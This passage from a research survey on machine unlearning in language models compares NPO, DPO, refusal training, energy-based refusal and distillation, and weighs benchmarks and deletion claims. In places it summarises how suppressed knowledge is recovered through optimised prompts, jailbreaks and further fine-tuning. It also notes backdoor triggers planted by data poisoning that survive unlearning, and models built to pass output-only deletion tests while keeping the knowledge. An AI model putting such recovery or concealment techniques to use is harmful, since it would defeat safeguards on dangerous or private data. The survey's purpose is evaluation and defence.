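Qin and colleagues give an example from TOFU in which the correct answer is that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English. After NPO, the model answered that she prefers to write in English but has also written in Korean. This looks like a paraphrase of the original answer that survived unlearning, although a model never trained on facts about her might also guess English. On a question about another author's award, the NPO model repeatedly output the word "nor", so NPO does not always prevent collapse.

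### The same loss term in different methods

DPO and PPO also contain a part that lowers the probability of some responses. So does GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores several responses to a prompt against their average. In DPO, this part is nearly the same as NPO. Both gradients are a weight times ∇log π_θ(y_l | x), and the two weights differ only by a constant factor as long as the preferred response keeps its original probability.

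Wang, Wang and colleagues asked whether this negative part does the same job in each method. They collected the final model's responses to held-out prompts, which they call endpoints. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated

$$\delta=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{part}}$$

L_end is the prediction loss on the endpoints, and L_part is the part of the training loss under study. A positive δ means that a small step on that part alone would make the final responses more likely. Because gradients add up, δ can be computed separately for the positive and negative parts at the same checkpoint. In checks on DPO and PPO, δ matched the actual effect of a single step almost perfectly.

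| Method | Models and training data | Direction of the negative part |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), TOFU | Towards the final responses throughout |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | Pythia-2.8B, UltraFeedback | No clear movement towards them |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, UltraFeedback | Away at first, towards them later |
| PPO, prompts from another dataset | Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, UltraFeedback | Away throughout |
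| GRPO | Gemma4-E4B, function calling | Mainly away, offsetting the positive part |

The NPO result is less surprising than it looks, because these runs had no other loss and the same updates produced the final responses. It was still not guaranteed, since PPO's complete updates scored close to zero. The result suggests that NPO moves steadily towards an implicit target. δ does not measure whether that target resembles the answers of a retrained model.

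Moving away from the final responses was not necessarily harmful. When Wang, Wang and colleagues removed the negative part early in DPO training, or the positive part later, the models won fewer comparisons against a baseline. They conclude that each part restrains the other at different stages. They think the negative part keeps the model exploring alternatives in PPO and GRPO. The scores are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

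The study used small models, and the roles could change at larger scale. Still, it weakens any argument that two methods must do the same thing because they share a loss term. The effect of training against a rejected response depends on whether that term is the whole loss, is paired with a preferred response, or is applied to new responses the model keeps generating during training.

### Unlearning as a way to align a model

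The strongest case for continuity between unlearning and alignment is Liu and colleagues' proposal to use one for the other, aligning models through unlearning. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes NPO as alignment that treats the text to be forgotten as the dispreferred response.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*. They first had Llama-2 unlearn random groups of 32 rejected responses and found that unlearning some groups made its alignment worse. So they developed a procedure that selects and weights the examples whose unlearning should help most. The table shows average scores from a reward model on the UltraFeedback dataset, where higher is better.

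| Model | Original | Retrained | PPO | DPO | Gradient ascent with selection | NPO with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −8.58 | −7.74 | −6.97 | −6.73 | −7.15 | −8.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.00 | −3.32 | −1.30 | −0.28 | 1.11 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −5.34 | −3.84 | −2.91 | −2.76 | −2.27 | −4.14 |

Gradient ascent with selection beat DPO on two of the three models. NPO did worse than gradient ascent on all three, perhaps because the weight that protects against collapse also limits how far the model can improve. On the SafeRLHF dataset, the approach had no clear advantage over DPO and PPO with Llama-2. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the lack of positive examples, since a model also needs to learn what to say. The approach also saves less data than it first appears to, because its selection procedure uses a reward function, which developers normally train on both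 preferred and rejected responses.

Feng and colleagues treat retraining as the gold standard for unlearning, but it improved Llama-3.1's score by only 1.7 points, compared with 6.1 for gradient ascent with selection. Going so far beyond the retrained reference is overshooting if the purpose is deletion, but a success if the purpose is alignment. The same loss and examples can serve both purposes, but training should stop at a different point for each.

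### Which test decides what NPO is

*SoK* lists NPO as a variant of gradient ascent, among the methods intended to remove knowledge. Yoon and colleagues have a category for methods that lower the probability of chosen outputs, and NPO's loss fits that description. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open whether surviving paraphrases are a failure of NPO, since its designers may have meant it to remove particular examples and not the concept behind them. Their wording leans towards the removal of examples, though, because they say that Li and co-authors' remedy effectively turns an untraining algorithm into an unlearning one.

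These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different tests. Judged by its loss, NPO is output suppression. The loss compares how likely the forgotten response is under the current and original models, and includes nothing about a retrained model or a wider concept. It is lowest at r = 0, where the current model gives the response zero probability. A retrained model rarely does that, and in Mara Lind's case it would probably still say "Turku". NPO run on the two deleted documents would make that answer less likely anyway. It would match the retrained model only if training stopped at the right moment or the retain set limited the suppression.

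NPO is intended as a deletion method. Zhang and colleagues define their task as making the model behave like one trained only on the retain set, and their main measure of forgetting compares it with such a model. This aim determines which test to apply to NPO but doesn't show that NPO passes it.

The resulting model is harder to judge than either, and TOFU is a poor test of it. TOFU's forget sets contain every question about the chosen authors, so a reference model retrained without those examples also lacks all knowledge of the authors. Passing TOFU therefore cannot settle the question Triantafillou and colleagues raise. A dataset like DUSK could, because some facts in the documents to be forgotten also appear in documents the model should keep.

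Even on TOFU, removing more knowledge does not always bring a model closer to the retrained model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested a version of NPO that weights each token separately. When they used it to unlearn 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, a score for remaining knowledge of those authors fell from 0.774 to 0.016, but the p-value for similarity to the retrained model was as low as before unlearning. Ordinary NPO left more knowledge, with a score of 0.076, but came closer to the retrained model. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the goal is to remove the knowledge or to reproduce the retrained model.

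Whether a method has achieved deletion depends only on the resulting model. A particular NPO run qualifies if its model is close enough to the retrained reference, and the same test applies to DPO or any other loss. NPO therefore can't be called a deletion method in advance. If it needs a label before the results are known, "output suppression" is safer because it describes what the loss does without implying that the model has lost anything.

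## Refusal training, knowledge removal and safety claims

Gradient ascent and NPO do not specify what the model should output in place of the forgotten answer. Refusal training does, by teaching the model to give a response such as "I don't know". Users then get a clear reply and no invented facts, but the model's weights may still contain the answer.

### Four ways to train a refusal

The simplest method fine-tunes the model on questions from the forget set with "I don't know" as the target answer. The loss is cross-entropy, −log π_θ("I don't know" | x), where x is the question. The old answer becomes less likely after that question only because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. The loss does not penalize the model for stating the same fact in other contexts.

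DPO can treat the refusal as the preferred response and the old answer as the rejected one, so training also pushes against the old wording. Yoon and colleagues class this as refusal because of the behaviour it teaches. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes DPO as knowledge deletion because it changes the weights. That is a weak reason, since fine-tuning on "I don't know" changes the weights too.

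Models trained to refuse often also refuse similar questions that they should answer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, used reinforcement learning to draw the boundary more precisely. They first fine-tuned the model on refusals, because a model that never refuses gives reinforcement learning nothing to reward. Then they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the forbidden questions about permitted subjects, for example by replacing Stephen King with J.K. Rowling, and trained on both kinds with the reward

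$$r=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{refuses}]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{names the subject}] & \text{forbidden question}\\ \beta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{does not refuse}]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{overlap}>\tau] & \text{permitted question}\end{cases}$$

Each 𝟙[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, α and β set the balance, and "overlap" compares the answer with the original model's. RULE needed only 12% of the forget set, plus a small number of rewritten questions, and beat earlier methods by up to 17.5% on forgetting. The trained model also refused related questions outside its training data. RULE teaches the model a rule about which subjects to refuse, whereas a model that had never read about King might behave similarly because it lacked the information. RULE's reward does not depend on whether the information is still in the weights.

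Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, changed the model's internal activations. They collected prompts that the model already declines, such as harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries, and computed

$$r_{UV}=\text{mean activation on declined prompts}-\text{mean activation on the forget set}.$$

They then trained the model to shift its activations by this vector on the forget set and leave them unchanged on the retain set. The training changes only one feed-forward matrix, or a few at most, so any knowledge of the subject stored in other layers remains.

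### What the model still knows after learning to refuse

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, 2025) compared refusal training with gradient ascent and SimNPO, a version of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference. They trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people. The biographies of a sixth of these people appeared ten times as often as the others. They also trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and the models could then correctly answer about 80% of the questions about the other half.

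Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned facts using only questions and answers, which let them test whether a model that failed a question could still complete the same fact in a biography. After gradient ascent on the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both common and rare biographies. But accuracy at completing biographies stayed about 20 points higher for common biographies than for rare ones. Larger models failed the questions as often but retained more of the biographies.

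After refusal training, accuracy at completing biographies never fell below 98%. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorised the response "I don't know", since the phrase had not appeared in their earlier training. Commercial chat models are already trained to decline, so the figure might differ for them. Still, the experiment shows that a refusal loss can fully suppress answers to questions while leaving the facts almost intact. Gradient ascent did lower accuracy on the biographies, but it also reduced accuracy on questions about unrelated people by about 25%.

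### Combining erasure with refusal

Yang, Yu and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both approaches by erasing knowledge in training and adding a refusal when the model runs. Their method uses a quantity called free energy, calculated from the score z_v that the model gives each possible next token v:

$$E=-T\log\sum_{v}e^{z_v/T}$$

T is a constant. They interpret low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer and high energy as a sign that it has none. Training raises the energy on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. When the finished system drafts an answer with energy above a threshold, it replaces the draft with a prewritten refusal.

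The table shows their results for forgetting a tenth of TOFU's invented authors with LLaMA-3.1-8B. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Erasure | Retention | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 | 7.46 | 6.14 |
| NPO | 6.63 | 6.61 | 1.01 |
| DPO | 6.12 | 6.83 | 7.28 |
| Energy training with refusal | 9.55 | 7.43 | 8.68 |

The system recognised every forgotten question, even inside jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.6% to 25.7%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell by about six points. Yang and colleagues also report little loss of performance after further training on the forgotten material.

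Free energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge, though. Adding the same number to every z_v changes the energy but leaves every probability unchanged, so a model could in principle have high energy and still give the old answer. Some of the high text quality also comes from the prewritten refusals, and anyone with the weights can run the model without those refusals.

None of the three scores compares the model with a retrained one, and the two are unlikely to match because of what the method aims for. According to the plain-language summary of *Distinguishable Deletion*, the model's output on forgotten content should resemble random sampling from the dictionary, whereas a retrained model would normally give a fluent guess.

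### Is the knowledge gone or only unexpressed?

In *SoK*, Ren and colleagues found no theoretical guarantee and no direct evidence that gradient ascent removes the influence of data from a language model. They cite an experiment in which optimised prompts recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In other work they review, the model's activations for forget-set examples formed a separate cluster after unlearning, far from those for both retained examples and examples the model had never seen. If the model had lost the forgotten examples, their activations should have resembled those for the never-seen ones. Instead, the model seems to detect the forgotten examples and fail in response. Adding a forgotten question to a prompt also made models fail an ordinary question next to it.

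Successful recovery does not always prove that knowledge survived. Ren and colleagues also describe attacks so strong that they can make a model produce text it never learned. Any test of recovery therefore needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn material such as scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly trained them again to test recovery. The table shows Yi-6B's accuracy after 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent at two learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

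| Learning rate | Data | Original | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | Forget set | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.000005 | Retain set | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | Forget set | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.00003 | Retain set | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The further training used the forget set, so the model could have learned some of that material from scratch. The recovery on the retain set is more telling, because the further training did not include that data. The model's internal activations also returned almost to their original state. At the higher learning rate, the forgetting lasted, but the model was useless.

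Xu and colleagues did find one case in which forgetting seemed to last and the model still worked, using a method that changed only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after further training, while accuracy on the retain set ended 12 points below its original level. But the further training used unrelated data, which is a much easier test to pass. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. They did not test a plain refusal loss, so the biography experiment is still the most direct evidence on refusal.

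Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, included the necessary comparison with models that never had the knowledge. They treated Korean as the ability to remove, and trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. In a second set of experiments, they removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

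Researchers trained a bilingual model to copy an English-only model's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So two models can give nearly identical answers and still differ in what remains in their weights.

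Distillation means training a new model to copy an existing one. Lee and colleagues found that when they distilled a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, the new model copied its suppressed behaviour but not its hidden ability. In some cases the new model resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. A version that uses less computing partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights before distillation. At its strongest setting, it matched data filtering with 60–80% of the computing needed for retraining. The experiments used small models and cleanly separated abilities, so removing a narrow topic from a large model may be harder.

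### What the benchmarks compare against

Many unlearning benchmarks measure whether the model still gives the right answer to questions about the forget set. A model that has lost the answer and a model that refuses to give it can both score low. Yoon and colleagues compare four widely used benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | A retrained model, using the probabilities of right and wrong answers |
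| MUSE | News articles or books | A retrained model for privacy leakage; for memorised text and facts, lower overlap with the original simply counts as better |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people | No retrained model; tests include hostile prompts |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | No retrained model; lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions counts as better |

TOFU is the only one of the four that measures forgetting mainly by similarity to a retrained model, and Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers use TOFU without that comparison. RWKU and WMDP are still useful, but they test whether knowledge or a hazardous ability is hard to elicit from the model, not whether particular data still affect it.

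LUNAR's results show how a score can favour refusal over actual retraining. When Shen and colleagues asked for the date of an invented contract, the retrained model gave a wrong date, while LUNAR's output was that the date could not be determined. The wrong date contradicts their description of a retrained model as one that openly states its inability to answer. Their main score combines overlap with the forgotten answers and loss of overlap on retained ones, and the ideal score is zero. On Llama-2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8 and the retrained model 34.1. Guesses can share words with the correct answer, but refusals rarely do. LUNAR may well be better for users, but its score is not evidence that it comes closer to deletion.

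### When a skill outlives the refusal

Some data teach a model a general skill as well as particular answers. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who, without permission, trains a model on step-by-step mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. The other company then demands that the developer make the model unlearn those solutions.

Suppose the model solved 40% of new mathematics problems before this training and 60% afterwards. The developer could get a perfect forgetting score by training it to refuse every problem in the unauthorised set. The model would still solve 60% of new problems, so the developer would keep the main benefit of the data. Deletion requires the unlearned model to perform about as well on new problems as a model retrained without the solutions. Its score must therefore fall to about 40% if the retrained model solves 40%, but can stay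 at 60% if the retrained model reaches that level from other sources.

A test for this kind of derived capability therefore needs new problems and a reference model. Unlike in the usual check that unlearning has not damaged the model, a drop in performance may be the correct result. The same issue arises when an attacker poisons the training data with examples that make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Refusing to repeat those examples does not remove the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues cite tests by Pawelczyk and co-authors in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects.

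### Three safety claims

A developer who says that a model has "unlearned" something could be making any of three claims. Each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not answer | Low disclosure across paraphrases, languages, jailbreaks and repeated sampling | A prompt that reliably gets the information |
| The knowledge stays unavailable after further training | Several kinds of further training, compared with a model that never had the knowledge | The model relearns faster than that comparison model |
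| The model is as if it had never trained on the data | Retraining without the data, a proof of similarity, or close agreement with a retrained reference, including on derived capabilities | A consistent difference from the reference, beyond normal variation between training runs |

The first claim is often enough for a hosted model whose users can only send prompts. *SoK* makes this point about commercial products. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly describes suppression as holding against attackers without access to the weights, but only "under standard conditions". The optimised prompts that recovered 54% of forgotten knowledge were not standard. A host that lets customers fine-tune the model also needs evidence for the second claim.

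The first claim is not enough for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove an external filter or train the model further. Resistance to relearning is the relevant standard for dangerous knowledge, but even a model trained on filtered data can learn the material if someone who already has it trains the model on it. A developer can reasonably claim at most that the model retains no dangerous knowledge that would make this training easier.

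A legal request for erasure fits the third claim best because it concerns particular data. Ren and colleagues say that data protection law "may demand strong guarantees of removal", so a regulator might accept less. Even then, refusal is a poor substitute for removal because the data still affects the model, and a model that answers questions about everyone except one chemist may reveal that she asked for erasure.

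Proving the third claim is difficult even with a retrained reference. Yang and Yeung built models that sharply lowered the scores of the forgotten answers and did nothing else. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed every test that relied only on outputs, so Yang and Yeung do not offer their tests as a guarantee against someone who deliberately hides knowledge. A regulator would have to examine how the developer produced the model as well as its outputs.

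The third claim is the strongest about the data, but it does not imply the other two. Deleting one collection of virology papers does not make an open-weight model safe, because other documents may contain the same material, as with Mara Lind's birthplace. A developer worried about misuse should therefore test for the dangerous ability directly, even after retraining.

Policymakers often expect unlearning to meet all these needs at once. In the 2025 conference version of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues describe it as a popular proposal for privacy, copyright and safety problems, but conclude that it can't be a general-purpose solution because of mismatches between these goals and the available methods. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) likewise distinguish three senses of unlearning that serve different people's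 needs.

Developers have made few public claims that can be held to these standards. Ren and colleagues reported in 2025 that no commercial product explicitly offered unlearning or was described as including it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that claims match the demonstrated results. A low score on forget-set questions supports a claim of non-disclosure, such as "the model no longer discusses this person", but not a claim of deletion, such as "we have removed this person's data from the model".

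Suppression may be all a company needs if it keeps the weights private and wants its chatbot to stop reciting a novel. It takes less compute than retraining and usually does less damage than aggressive attempts at removal. It becomes risky if the company later releases the weights or allows fine-tuning, because the original tests no longer cover how people can use the model. Companies that already use distillation to make smaller models could reduce that risk with little extra work if they suppress the unwanted knowledge first and start the smaller model from fresh weights.
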